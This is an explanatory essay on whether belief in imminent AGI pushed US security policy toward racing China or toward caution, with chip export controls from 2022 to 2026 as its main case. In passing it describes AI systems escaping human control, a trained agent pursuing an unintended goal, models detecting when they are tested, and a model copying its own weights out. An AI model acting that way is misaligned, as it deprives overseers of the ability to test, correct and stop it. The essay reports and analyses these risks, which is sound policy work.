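# Did belief in imminent AGI push US security policy toward racing or toward caution?

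## What officials came to believe about AGI, and what could follow from it

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most cognitive tasks at least as well as capable humans. Since about 2021, and more openly since 2023, some US officials have believed that AGI is likely within a few years. People who follow the subject call this having "short timelines"; a plainer name is "imminence belief". The belief matters for national security because AGI could do much of the work of weapons designers, hackers, intelligence analysts and, perhaps most importantly, AI researchers.

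How a government should respond is far less clear. An official who expects AGI in three years can conclude that the United States has to build it before China does, or that the country should slow down and test what its companies are building. Mark Beall, formerly of the Pentagon, wanted both in *DoD & AGI Preparedness* (Beall, 2025), a talk to technologists and policymakers. Beall said the country had perhaps three years, and on that basis asked for tighter export controls, deregulation and much faster military use of AI, along with classified tests of dangerous models and a treaty with China.

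### What the terms mean

Definitions of AGI vary. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) sets the bar at the level of "the most competent humans". In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection commissioned by the research organization RAND and the University of Pennsylvania's Perry World House, each contributor chose their own definition. Miles Brundage, formerly of OpenAI, forecast there that by 2027 AI would be capable of most economically valuable tasks that people do on a computer. That is a lower bar than matching the best humans at nearly everything, so someone could accept Brundage's date but reject it for AGI in the stricter sense. Officials who disagree about when AGI will come may therefore be disagreeing partly about what it is.

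Superintelligence is AI far more capable than any human. Rendall and colleagues suggest that it might be as far ahead of people as people are of frogs or field mice. Politicians use the word more loosely. The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), a bill from Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, defines it as AI that can work autonomously for long stretches in open-ended settings, can match or exceed human performance across most domains, and could modify itself in ways that get around human control. Because AI that only matches humans can meet the performance test, the definition includes much of what other people call AGI.

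In September 2026, President Donald Trump signed an executive order making "Super Intelligence" the government's label for AI in general, as summarized in the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). Croxton (2026) pointed out in *'Super Intelligence'* that this rebranded AI with an existing term of art. Carter (2026), in *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*, reported the launch, a few days after the order, of a task force under that label. The task force's name alone is therefore not evidence that anyone in the White House expects machines to surpass humans. The arguments about racing and caution concern superintelligence in that older sense.

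Compute is the computing power needed to train and run AI, and most of it comes from specialized chips in data centers. A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given time, and a frontier company is one that builds such models. Because the most capable models change every few months, lawmakers who want to regulate them sometimes set a compute threshold instead. Hawley and Blumenthal chose to cover any model trained with more than 10^26 operations (a one followed by 26 zeros).

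Loss of control occurs when AI systems act against human intentions and people cannot correct or stop them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* reserves the term for cases where regaining control is either impossible or extremely costly. Senators Hawley and Blumenthal define it much more broadly, to include any case in which a system departs from its operators' rules. Loss of control happens regularly by the senators' definition, but by the report's it was still hypothetical when the report came out in February 2026, and experts disagreed about whether it would ever happen.

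### The argument for racing

Premise by premise, the argument for racing runs:

1. AGI is near.
2. Whoever builds it first gains a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead large enough to dominate all rivals lastingly.
3. China is trying to build it first.
4. So the United States must be first.

This argument depends almost entirely on the idea of a decisive strategic advantage. With most technologies, a lead of a few months is worth little because the follower copies the leader. AGI might differ because it could do AI research. If an American company reached AGI three months ahead of a Chinese one, its systems could spend those months helping to design better systems, which would be better still at designing their successors. By the time the Chinese company reached AGI, the American company might have something close to superintelligence. Researchers call this feedback loop an intelligence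 explosion.

The leader would still have to turn its better AI into power over other countries. Rendall and colleagues write that some analysts worry about AI being used to find and destroy a rival's submarines and mobile missile launchers, or to build a missile defense that nothing gets through. Either one would mean the rival could no longer deter an attack with its nuclear weapons.

James Fearon, a political scientist who contributed to the RAND collection, thinks this very unlikely. Nobody can rehearse a disarming first strike under real conditions, and the defender can respond with decoys, random movements and other ways of delivering a warhead. He thinks even a country with an enormous AGI-driven economy could not safely invade a nuclear-armed peer. His argument seems strong on disarming strikes but weaker on forms of dominance that stop short of invasion. Karl Mueller, another contributor,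 adds that governments act on what they believe, which matters a lot for explaining policy. If leaders think a rival is about to gain a decisive advantage, they may race, or attack, even if Fearon is right.

The premise about China is also disputed, since Rendall and colleagues see no public sign that Beijing is trying to reach superintelligence first. And the argument depends on an unstated premise that whoever builds AGI will be able to control it, because the United States gains the advantage only if the system does what Americans want.

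### The argument for caution

The opposing argument denies exactly that:

1. AGI is near.
2. Nobody can yet reliably control it.
3. Haste makes accidents likelier.
4. So the United States should slow down, test its systems and cooperate with other countries.

The worry about control comes from the way developers train AI. They reward a system for behaving as they want, but good behavior in training does not reveal why the system behaves that way. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an AI agent that researchers trained to collect a coin that always lay in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot, because it had learned a rule that worked perfectly in training but was not the one they intended. The mistake was harmless, and the researchers noticed it at once. With a very capable system, they might not catch such a mistake before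 it did harm, particularly as frontier models can now often detect when they are being tested.

Rendall and colleagues argue that a developer who ignores safety can build AGI more quickly and easily. A race would shorten the time available for safety research, pull money and people away from it, and make competitors less willing to share what they learn. Brundage maintains that companies already cut corners under commercial pressure. Governments might go further, and Rendall and colleagues quote a warning from Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Aleksandr Wang, who recall the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red" and fear that officials would accept a double-digit risk of losing control rather than fall behind.

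The weakest step in this argument is the conclusion that the United States should slow down. If it slows and a less careful developer does not, the danger may stay the same or grow, so the conclusion has to include cooperation. Sarah Kreps, also writing in the RAND collection, objects for a different reason. Kreps thinks the dangerous time is the period before AGI, when no state knows how far its rivals have got and miscalculation is easy. A slow approach would prolong that period, so Kreps prefers a faster and more open race. This argument for speed does not depend on anyone winning a decisive advantage, but the collection's editors question whether competitors in a race would be open with each other.

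### Where the two arguments part

The arguments for racing and for caution both assume that AGI is imminent and would be hugely consequential. If it were three years away but only about as important as the smartphone, there would be little reason to race for it or to hold it back. The two sides disagree mostly about whether the builder of AGI can control it, and whether China will keep developing it whatever the United States does.

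Someone who thinks that AGI can be controlled, and that China will pursue it regardless, has a reason to race. Someone who thinks that nobody can control AGI yet, and that China would hold back if the United States did, has a reason to slow down. The choice is harder for someone who thinks that nobody can control AGI yet but that China will press on anyway. In June 2024, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, proposed that the United States compete fiercely, build up a lead, and then use part of that lead to work on safety. Fear of losing control can therefore become an argument for racing. Rendall and colleagues reply that this plan works only if China does not attack in the meantime and if a government that has just won the race wants to use its lead for safety.

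Believing that AGI is imminent therefore doesn't by itself commit officials to racing or caution. It may call for little more than preparation. In *America Should Assume the Worst About AI*, Chorev and Predd (2025) advise national security leaders, whether optimistic or skeptical about AI, to prepare for AI-driven crises that could come this decade, perhaps during the current presidential term.

### How the belief reached government

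The best-known statement of belief in imminent AGI by someone from inside the government came in March 2025, when Ben Buchanan, who had been President Joe Biden's adviser on AI, spoke to Ezra Klein of *The New York Times* for a podcast episode titled "The Government Knows A.G.I. Is Coming". The Marketing AI Institute's *The Government Knows AGI Is Coming (And We’re Not Ready)* reports Buchanan's forecast that AI systems will be able to handle virtually any cognitive task a human can do, probably during Trump's second term, which ends in January 2029. Understanding AI's *Nobody knows what to do about AGI* describes his forecast slightly more loosely, saying he thinks transformative AI is likely before the end of the decade.

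Buchanan told Klein that the Biden team had been laying a foundation for something that would arrive after it left office. Klein pressed him on why, if the most transformative technology in history was two or three years away, the discussion turned hazy as soon as anyone asked what to do. Buchanan answered that seeing where the trend was heading was consistent with having no detailed plan for 2027 or 2028, and described the chip controls as an early step that gained time. He was a former official defending his record, so his account is weak evidence of why the administration did any particular thing. It is better evidence that a senior adviser could firmly believe AGI was near without strongly favoring either racing or caution.

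Others thought the forecast itself was wrong. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus agreed that AGI would matter a great deal but wrote in *Ezra Klein's new take on AGI* that Klein was far too certain it was close. Shortly before, most experts had been more cautious than Buchanan. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2023 survey in which 2,778 experts put the chance of AI outperforming humans at nearly all tasks by 2047 at 50%. Estimated timelines have shortened quickly since.

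Officials of the two administrations also disagreed about timing. In August 2025 David Sacks, Trump's adviser on AI and crypto, wrote that "Doomer narratives were wrong". His post, which Marginal Revolution's *David Sacks is correct* (2025) reproduces at length, disputed the idea of a rapid take-off to AGI. Sacks pointed out that the leading models had similar scores and that companies kept overtaking one another, which should not happen if the leading company's AI were improving itself and leaving the rest behind. Sriram Krishnan, another White House official, wrote on X that the notion of imminent AGI had been harmful and was "now effectively proven wrong".

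Sacks's observation was fair for mid-2025, but it was weak evidence about a feedback loop that might start later, once AI did a large share of AI research. By November 2026, Croxton (2026) was reporting in *‘I was seriously wrong’* that experts thought superintelligence might arrive as soon as the following year and that AI was already speeding up research.

Sacks's post takes away a reason for racing, since being first by a few months is worth much less if no lead can compound. Yet Axios' *David Sacks' "Goldilocks" scenario* (2025) quotes Sacks praising the competition among five American companies because it helps America win. Evidently an official can want to win an AI race without believing that AGI is imminent, so a racing policy is not in itself a sign of that belief. Critics at the AI Now Institute, a research group, see little difference between the Biden and Trump administrations.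 The institute's *The AGI Mythology* portrays the government under both as "chief enabler" of American firms in a race to AGI.

### Ten cases, 2022–2026

The belief was in circulation, among some officials at least, while Washington took or debated these steps:

- October 2022: The Commerce Department restricts exports of advanced AI chips to China.
- October 2023: Biden signs an executive order on the safety of AI.
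- October 2024: Biden issues a national security memorandum on AI.
- November 2024: A commission that advises Congress on China proposes a Manhattan Project to build AGI.
- January 2025: Biden orders agencies to offer federal land for AI data centers.
- June 2025: The Commerce Department renames its AI Safety Institute (AISI) the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).
- July 2025: The Pentagon announces contracts with frontier companies, each worth up to $200 million.
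- September 2025: Hawley and Blumenthal introduce their bill on testing advanced AI.
- June 2026: Trump signs *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), an order on government access to frontier models before release.
- Late 2026: Talks between the United States and China on AI risk, which began in 2024, turn to superintelligence.

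## How to tell a racing policy from a cautious one

Almost any AI measure can be labeled "national security", so the label does not show whether officials were racing or being cautious. Their purpose is better evidence. A racing policy is meant to get the United States to more powerful AI sooner, or to keep a rival from getting there. A cautious policy is meant to slow, test, limit or prepare for American AI because of what the AI itself could do. A dual-purpose policy can serve either aim.

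*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) also defines racing by its motive. Under this definition, a country races if its decisions about advanced AI come mainly from the goal of reaching AGI before anyone else. Its priorities are then to leave its own developers unrestricted and to slow down everyone else's. But motives are hard to observe, and officials usually have several at once, so it is easier to begin with what a measure does.

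### Five things a measure can do

| Effect | Invented example | Usually goes with |
|---|---|---|
| Slows a rival | A ban on selling it a certain type of chip | Racing |
| Speeds up American AI | A tax credit for training large models | Racing |
| Restrains American AI | A limit on how fast companies may scale up training | Caution |
| Builds knowledge and readiness | A government team that studies how models fail | Either |
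| Sets up cooperation | A deal with China to inspect each other's data centers | Caution, mostly |

One measure can have several of these effects. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* describes a US policy that had both effects in the top two rows, helping American companies pursue AGI while slowing China down. Restraint of American AI is the clearest sign of caution, because someone who only wanted to win would have little reason to accept the delay.

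Cooperation with China can be part of either a racing policy or a cautious one. Axios' *The 3 big conflicts in AI race against China* (2026) reports Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent's view that a safety protocol with China was possible only because the United States was ahead. On that view, a government that wants a safety agreement has a reason to protect its lead.

### Why purpose and effect need separate entries

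A measure such as chip export controls can fail to do what its supporters want. Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs* treats the idea that the controls will throttle China's chip production and widen the American lead as an assumption, which could turn out to be false. In *Early US policy priorities for AGI*, a guest post on the blog of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, Nick Marsh says the controls would deny China a lot of compute if AGI came soon, but they also encourage smuggling and push China to build up its own chip industry. If those effects outweighed the loss of compute, the controls would still have been an attempt to slow a rival, even though they failed.

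A policy's effect also doesn't show what belief was behind it. In ChinaTalk's *Ben Buchanan on AI and Cyber*, an interview recorded in late 2025, Biden's former AI adviser said the chip controls made sense without any assumptions about AGI. The administration had justified them by citing the chips' uses, including in nuclear weapons and codebreaking.

Safety measures can misfire too. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models three American companies that compete for a commercial prize while sharing the risk of a catastrophe. At first each company puts 5% of its compute into safety research and 50% into making its models more capable. When Gan forces all of them to raise the safety share to 25%, they raise the capability share to 75%, because extra speed has become less dangerous. The risk of catastrophe still falls, from 75% to about 54%, but a measure meant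 as caution has made the companies race harder. (The 75% is a scenario figure borrowed from the AI Futures Project, so the direction of the change matters more than the exact numbers.)

An assessment of each real measure should record both what officials said they wanted and what happened. When the two differ, the officials may have been hiding their reasons, or they may have been wrong about how companies or China would respond.

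### Three hard examples

A law requiring frontier companies to protect their model weights from foreign spies would be dual-purpose, because someone who wants to race and someone who wants to be careful could both vote for it. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who copies them can run the model without paying to train it. Protecting them would slow a rival and also keep a dangerous model away from people who would strip out its safeguards.

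A rule requiring AI companies to protect their models from theft has an unclear effect on the race. Marsh points out that poor security works a bit like transparency, so very good security could help a company hide an intelligence explosion from outsiders. A company that expects its models to be stolen also has less reason to hurry. If the rule also required companies to stop a model from copying its own weights to an outside computer, its drafters were probably worried about the AI as well as China.

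A rule requiring companies to tell the Commerce Department whenever they begin a training run above some compute threshold would slow almost nobody. It would give the government knowledge it could use to schedule safety tests or to decide which model the military should buy first. It could also help prepare for cooperation with China. Marsh favors a registry of AI chips partly because neither the United States nor China would trust an agreement if it suspected the other of hiding compute. The reporting rule therefore belongs under knowledge and readiness, and whether it serves racing or caution depends on what people do with the reports.

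The hardest policy to classify is a test that gives spy agencies a new model a month before the public gets it. The agencies check whether the model can help design weapons or break into networks, and meanwhile use it for their own work. This speeds up American intelligence and builds knowledge about the model's dangers. But the test is a restraint only if the agencies can delay the release of a model that does badly, or if the company reliably does so itself. The same condition applies to the testing order that Trump signed in June 2026.

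### The argument that slowing a rival buys time

The table lists slowing a rival as racing, but many people defend it as caution. They argue that a developer with a competitor close behind can't stop to check its work without losing its lead. A longer lead would let the developer be careful and still stay ahead, so in their view, denying China chips makes American AI safer.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, thinks slowing down made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangerous behavior of stronger ones. By September 2026, he thought that even an extra year or two spent on making AI systems act as their developers intend could greatly reduce the risk.

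Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, who oppose racing, acknowledge that safety research may depend on having very capable models, both to study and to help do the research. If so, a month gained early is worth less than a month gained late, when the leader already has such models. Marsh describes a plan called "burn the lead", much like Aschenbrenner's, in which the United States gets at least a year ahead and then uses the most capable AI it can still control to work on safety. Marsh would much rather have an agreement with China, and a bigger lead could help or hurt the chances of one because it gives China more reason to bargain and the United States less.

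The obvious weakness is that the leader may not use the time. Buchanan conceded this to ChinaTalk, saying that the best defense of the lead in compute is that it buys time, and that a country gets "zero points" if it then fails to use that time. He then mainly discussed how to get AI into military and intelligence work, where he feared other countries would move faster. That is a good use of a lead, but it isn't caution in the sense meant here. Slowing a rival therefore counts as cautious only if somebody has a plan, and preferably an obligation, to use the time for safety.

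### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) offers a simple model for examining how much a longer lead would help a leader who wants to be careful. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability *c* and chooses a safety level *s*, from 0 for no precautions to 1 for complete safety. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

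A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. At an enmity of 0, the team doesn't mind who wins, and at 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Now let everyone know everyone else's capability, and call the leader's advantage over the runner-up Δ. The runner-up has two options:

1. It can overtake, but only by cutting its own safety to just below *s* − Δ. Its AI then works with about that probability, so overtaking is worth about *s* − Δ.
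2. It can let the leader win. The leader's AI works with probability *s*, and the runner-up values that success at 1 − *e*, so staying behind is worth *s*(1 − *e*).

The runner-up stays behind as long as *s*(1 − *e*) is at least *s* − Δ, which simplifies to *s* ≤ Δ/*e*. The leader can therefore choose a safety level as high as its lead divided by the enmity, up to a maximum of 1.

| Lead (Δ) | Enmity (*e*) | Leader's safety (*s*) | Chance of disaster |
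|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 80% |
| 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 60% |
| 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 20% |
| 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.4 | 60% |

The first three rows support the buying-time argument, since safety rises in step with the lead. The last row shows the catch. Compared with the second row, both the lead and the enmity have doubled, and the leader is no safer. The enmity that matters in the calculation is the runner-up's, because the runner-up decides whether to gamble. If chip controls double the American lead but also double Beijing's dread of an American victory, they achieve nothing for safety. Nobody knows how large that second effect is. (The leads are in the model's own units and do not convert into months.)

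The model also assumes that only the winner's AI can cause a disaster, but trailing developers may be the reckless ones. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), pairs of players chose repeatedly between safe and unsafe development, and falling behind made players more likely to choose unsafe development. A game between two volunteers is weak evidence about governments. Still, if a careless Chinese system could do great damage without being first, slowing China might add to the danger.

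Armstrong and colleagues find that the race is safest when no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. With two teams, an enmity of 0.5 and capabilities anywhere from 0 to 0.5, their formulas give a 50% chance of disaster if neither team knows either capability and 67% if both teams know both. A duty to report training runs might therefore be safer if the government kept the reports secret, although secrecy would make it harder to build trust with China.

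### American companies also race each other

The main objection to the buying-time argument is that the United States has several competing teams. In the model, Δ is the gap between the leader and the runner-up, even if both are American. If an American company is 0.4 ahead of the best Chinese developer but only 0.05 ahead of another American company, Δ is 0.05. At an enmity of 0.5, the leader's safety level is then 0.1, and slowing China further would not change that.

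American companies may mind one another's success less than Beijing would mind it. Armstrong and colleagues give every team the same enmity, but the calculation can be done separately for each rival. If the enmity between the two American companies were only 0.1, the leader's safety level would rise to 0.5. But they do compete hard. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, describes an "outright race" for market share and investors' money. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that a company that delays a model for extra testing risks losing customers to a less careful one.

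Gan estimates that one company can do little alone. In the model, the three companies race from AI that automates software engineering for machine learning to AI that outperforms human scientists in every field in 18 months, with a 75% risk of catastrophe on the way. If one of them almost stops its capability research, the other two slow down only partly, and the risk falls to 57%. A rule that held all three to the same low level would stretch the period to 69 months and cut the risk to 6%.

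The reply to the objection is based on that gap. The government could coordinate the companies so that none of them would lose its place by slowing down, and they could then use the national lead.

But Gan leaves out foreign competitors, and 69 months is 51 more than the racing companies take. A US government that feared losing to China could not allow such a delay unless China was more than four years behind or agreed to slow down too. Axios cites a Commerce Department analysis that put DeepSeek V4 Pro, a leading Chinese model, only about eight months behind the American frontier. Gan also calculates that the best common rule delaying arrival by no more than 12 months would leave the risk at 47%. A longer lead would allow a longer delay, so the buying-time argument has some merit, but it requires a rule at home as well as a slower rival abroad.

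Such a rule faces legal and political obstacles. Competitors who agree to slow down may break antitrust law, and Amodei says some kinds of coordination will need government support. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the industry's request for an antitrust exemption a ruse. Legislation would avoid part of this dispute because competitors wouldn't need a private agreement. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes a law that includes speed limits for frontier companies, and also supports keeping the export controls.

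The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump and leaders of six AI and chip companies signed on September 29, 2026, is much weaker. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that the companies promised internal controls, outside auditors and board committees to review the results, and that Trump called the accord "morally binding". The accord has no penalties and, as Gan points out, no limit on how fast anyone develops AI. Companies may learn more about the dangers of their models under it, but each still has the same reason to hurry.

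## Export controls on AI chips, 2022–2026

Since October 2022 the United States has limited China's access to advanced AI chips and the machines that make them. The controls are meant to slow China down, so they count as racing unless someone uses the delay to work on safety. They also help test how belief in imminent AGI affected policy, because the Biden White House, which created them, had an AI adviser who came to hold that belief, while the Trump White House that followed had advisers who rejected it.

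### How the controls work

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security runs the controls. It sets a performance threshold rather than listing forbidden chips by name, and a company needs a license to ship anything above it to certain countries. The bureau also announces how it will treat license applications. Under a "presumption of denial" it refuses nearly all of them, while under "case-by-case review" an applicant has a real chance. The government can therefore reopen a market by changing how it reviews applications, even if the threshold stays the same.

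The main measure is total processing performance (TPP). This is the number of operations a chip can do per second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. The A100, Nvidia's leading AI chip for most of 2022, does 312 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is 312 × 16 = 4,992. Its successor, the H100, has a TPP of about 15,800.

Most advanced AI chips are made in Taiwan, where ordinary limits on American exports would not apply to them. So the US uses the "foreign direct product rule" to extend its license requirement to chips that foreign factories make with American technology, software or tools. Practically every advanced chip factory depends on American tools, so Taiwan's TSMC cannot make a powerful AI chip for a Chinese designer without a US license.

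The controls also cover chipmaking equipment, because China could still build its own chip factories. The United States has less control over this equipment because some of the most important machines are Dutch or Japanese, so the Biden administration negotiated with both governments. Ben Buchanan, Biden's AI adviser, told ChinaTalk that the administration could have been more aggressive by applying the foreign direct product rule to equipment as well. His interviewer, Jordan Schneider, pointed out that without this step, exports of chipmaking equipment to China doubled after the controls began.

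### Tightening under Biden

The first rule, issued on October 7, 2022, required a license to export a chip to China if it scored at least 4,800 on the processing measure and could exchange at least 600 gigabytes per second with other chips. The second test mattered because training a large model takes thousands of chips working together. A separate clause covered chips bound for Chinese supercomputers, defined as machines capable of 100 quadrillion operations per second on 64-bit numbers. The equipment limits applied to factories making advanced memory or processors at 16 or 14 nanometers and below.

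Nvidia soon had a chip for China that complied with the export controls. The A800 had the same processing power as the A100 but exchanged data with other chips at only 400 gigabytes per second.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), which took effect on November 17, 2023, closed this gap by dropping the test of connection speed. Any chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more now needed a license. The bureau also added a measure called performance density, which is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimeters, so that customers couldn't buy larger numbers of small but efficient chips instead. A chip with a TPP of only 1,600 needed a license if its density reached 5.92. Buchanan says he would have used density in 2022 if he could do it again. A firm with its headquarters in China now also needed a license for a data center outside China,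 according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS Clarifies Export Licensing Requirement for Advanced Computing Items*.

Nvidia adapted again with a new chip, the H20. The revised rule had a lower band for weaker chips, starting at a TPP of 2,400, or at a density of 3.2 for chips with a TPP of at least 1,600. The H20 fell below both thresholds, with a TPP of 2,368 and a density of about 2.9. Its memory, however, was faster than the H100's, at 4,000 gigabytes per second. A chip running a finished model spends much of its time fetching the model's weights from memory, so the H20 was good for running models, though poor for training them.

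The Bureau of Industry and Security released its next rule, *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing*, on December 2, 2024. It restricted high-bandwidth memory, the stacks of fast memory that sit beside the processor in an AI chip. The threshold was 2 gigabytes per second per square millimeter of the stack. The limits applied to memory sold separately, which Chinese companies needed for their own AI chips, but did not restrict the H20. The rule also restricted more types of chipmaking equipment and extended the foreign direct product rule to some equipment made abroad. The bureau said this extension was meant to impair the ability of certain countries and companies to produce advanced chips. Buchanan thinks the memory limits came about two years late.

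A week before Biden left office, the Bureau of Industry and Security extended the controls worldwide through its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule. The rule divided countries into three groups. Eighteen close allies could buy freely, China and other countries under US arms embargoes could buy almost nothing, and most of the rest faced a national cap through 2027 of 790 million in total processing performance (TPP), or roughly 50,000 H100s. The rule also created the first export control on model weights. This control covered closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations, the threshold Senators Hawley and Blumenthal later used in their bill. Companies had until May 15, 2025 to comply with most of the rule.

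### What the Biden officials believed

Buchanan traces the controls to a small group that arrived at the White House in 2021, including himself, Tarun Chhabra, Saif Khan, Chris McGuire and Teddy Collins. They were convinced that computing power would decide who led in AI.

Buchanan had reached this view between 2018 and 2020, as researchers worked out scaling laws, which describe how AI systems improve as developers use more compute. He singles out a 2020 paper by Dario Amodei and others who later founded Anthropic, in which ten times as much compute cut a language model's prediction error by about 11%, a pattern that held across a huge range of sizes. The result implied that a country with far fewer chips would have worse AI, however good its researchers were, though it gave no date for AGI. GPT-3, which OpenAI released a few months later, was further evidence for scaling. The group then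 spent 2021 and 2022 getting the controls through the government, and finished nearly two months before ChatGPT appeared.

They needed the backing of Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, who Buchanan says gave them "a lot of rope". On September 16, 2022, three weeks before the first rule, Sullivan said in a speech that staying a couple of generations ahead of rivals in key technologies was no longer enough. For advanced chips, he said, "we must maintain as large of a lead as possible." This was a racing doctrine, but the argument for it did not depend on expecting AGI. Sullivan argued that some technologies are foundational and multiply a country's strength in everything else, and he counted biotechnology and clean energy among them as well as computing.

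The official justifications were narrower still. In 2022 the bureau warned that China could use the chips to develop weapons of mass destruction, speed up military decisions and commit human rights abuses. Buchanan recalls that the administration also cited code-breaking.

The chip threshold shows that the officials who chose it wanted to hold back Chinese AI in general, and that weapons design was not their main concern. Simulating a nuclear explosion generally requires 64-bit numbers, whereas AI works well with 16 bits or fewer. The A100 manages at most 19.5 trillion operations per second on 64-bit numbers. Multiplied by 64, that gives 1,248, far below the threshold of 4,800. The chip crossed the threshold only because of its speed at the lower-precision arithmetic used for AI. The supercomputer clause, which did count 64-bit operations, was a much better fit for weapons laboratories. If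 officials had been concerned only with weapons and codes, that clause and a list of military buyers would have covered most of the problem.

But someone could want to hold back Chinese AI without expecting AGI in a few years. They could look at the scaling laws in 2021 and conclude that AI would transform hacking and intelligence analysis, while having no opinion on when it would match a human at everything. Buchanan says he believed roughly this at the time. He has some reason to present himself as farsighted and some reason to reassure people who find AGI far-fetched, but his account fits the thresholds in the chip controls. It also fits the distinction he draws between the controls and the CHIPS Act, the 2022 law that subsidizes American chip factories. He calls that law "not an AGI-focused policy at all" but says only that the chip controls don't *need* AGI assumptions. That leaves open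 whether some of the people who proposed the controls had such assumptions anyway.

The people who proposed the controls also needed others to approve them. Buchanan's own view was "maximalist", and he says Sullivan had to weigh it against other concerns. Other agencies had to agree too. A belief in very powerful AI may explain why five people spent two years on chips when the rest of the White House was busy with COVID, Afghanistan and Ukraine. Rivalry with China and the military uses that officials could already name seem more likely to have persuaded everyone else.

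By January 2025 officials were describing AI in terms closer to AGI. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security, its head, Alan Estevez, defended the Diffusion Rule by saying that AI "will only grow more powerful" and produce highly capable models with both civilian and military uses. The control on model weights fits this outlook, since it was aimed mostly at models that companies had not yet built. Yet the White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) also gave commercial and diplomatic reasons. It warned of cyberattacks and mass surveillance, and said the world's AI should run "on American rails".

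### Loosening under Trump

The Trump administration announced in May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, that it would rescind the Diffusion Rule. Cassidy Levy Kent's *BIS Reverses Course on AI Diffusion Rule* lists the reasons the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) gave: the rule burdened industry, offended the countries it placed in the second tier and stifled American innovation.

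The administration reversed its policy on Nvidia's H20 chip within a few months. In April 2025 it told Nvidia that it needed a license to sell the chip to China, citing the risk that Chinese supercomputers would use it. In July Nvidia announced that the government had promised to grant the licenses. In August Nvidia and its competitor AMD agreed to give the government 15% of their revenue from licensed chip sales to China.

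In December 2025, Trump said Nvidia could also sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers if the government received 25%. The H200 is an H100 with more and faster memory, and it has almost seven times the H20's processing power. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (January 15, 2026) then moved certain chips from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review. To qualify, a chip must have a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. Sellers must also show that the exports won't cause shortages for American customers, and exports to China may not exceed half of what the seller ships in the United States.

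| Nvidia chip | TPP | Access for Chinese buyers |
|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | License needed from October 2022 |
| A800 | 4,992 | No license needed until the 2023 revision |
| H20 | 2,368 | License needed from April 2025; sales approved that summer |
| H200 | about 15,800 | Case-by-case review from January 2026 |
| B200 | about 36,000 | Still above the limit for case-by-case review |

In a little over three years, the government went from restricting the A100 to considering sales of a chip with three times its processing power. The gap between the best chip China could buy and the best American chip did not close, because Nvidia's best chip improved even faster.

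### The case for selling, and the reply

David Sacks and Sriram Krishnan, the Trump officials who doubted that AGI was imminent, wanted the United States to sell its technology widely. If the first country to reach AGI gains a decisive advantage, China's compute over the next few years is crucial and long-run market share hardly matters. If AGI is distant, AI looks more like mobile phones or operating systems, where the winner is the country whose products everyone else builds on. Sacks and Krishnan therefore judged success by how much of the world's AI ran on American chips and models. Sacks argued that a country that couldn't buy American technology would turn to Huawei, the leading Chinese maker of AI chips.

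Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said in July 2025 that the United States should sell China enough for its developers to become "addicted" to American technology. Developers write their programs for Nvidia's software, and switching to Huawei means rewriting and retesting them. A Chinese company that can't buy from Nvidia has to do that work, and afterward it has less reason to return to Nvidia.

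Nvidia had a financial interest in arguing against the controls, but it also had evidence. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, called them "a failure" in May 2025, saying that Nvidia's share of the Chinese market had fallen from 95% to 50% in four years while Chinese competitors gained money and motivation.

People who want tighter limits reply that Huawei is limited by supply. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Bureau of Industry and Security under Trump, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei would make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year. If Huawei can sell everything it makes, an Nvidia chip sold to China adds to the country's compute without displacing a Huawei chip. Beijing also wants to be self-sufficient whatever Washington does. In August 2025, weeks after the United States had agreed to H20 sales, Chinese authorities were urging companies not to buy the chip.

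The reply to Nvidia's argument is persuasive as long as Huawei can't make enough good chips to meet Chinese demand. Once it can, American sales would take customers from it, and Nvidia's argument would become much stronger. So the dispute is partly about timing. An official who thinks the next three years will decide everything should want to withhold chips now, even if that makes Huawei stronger in 2032.

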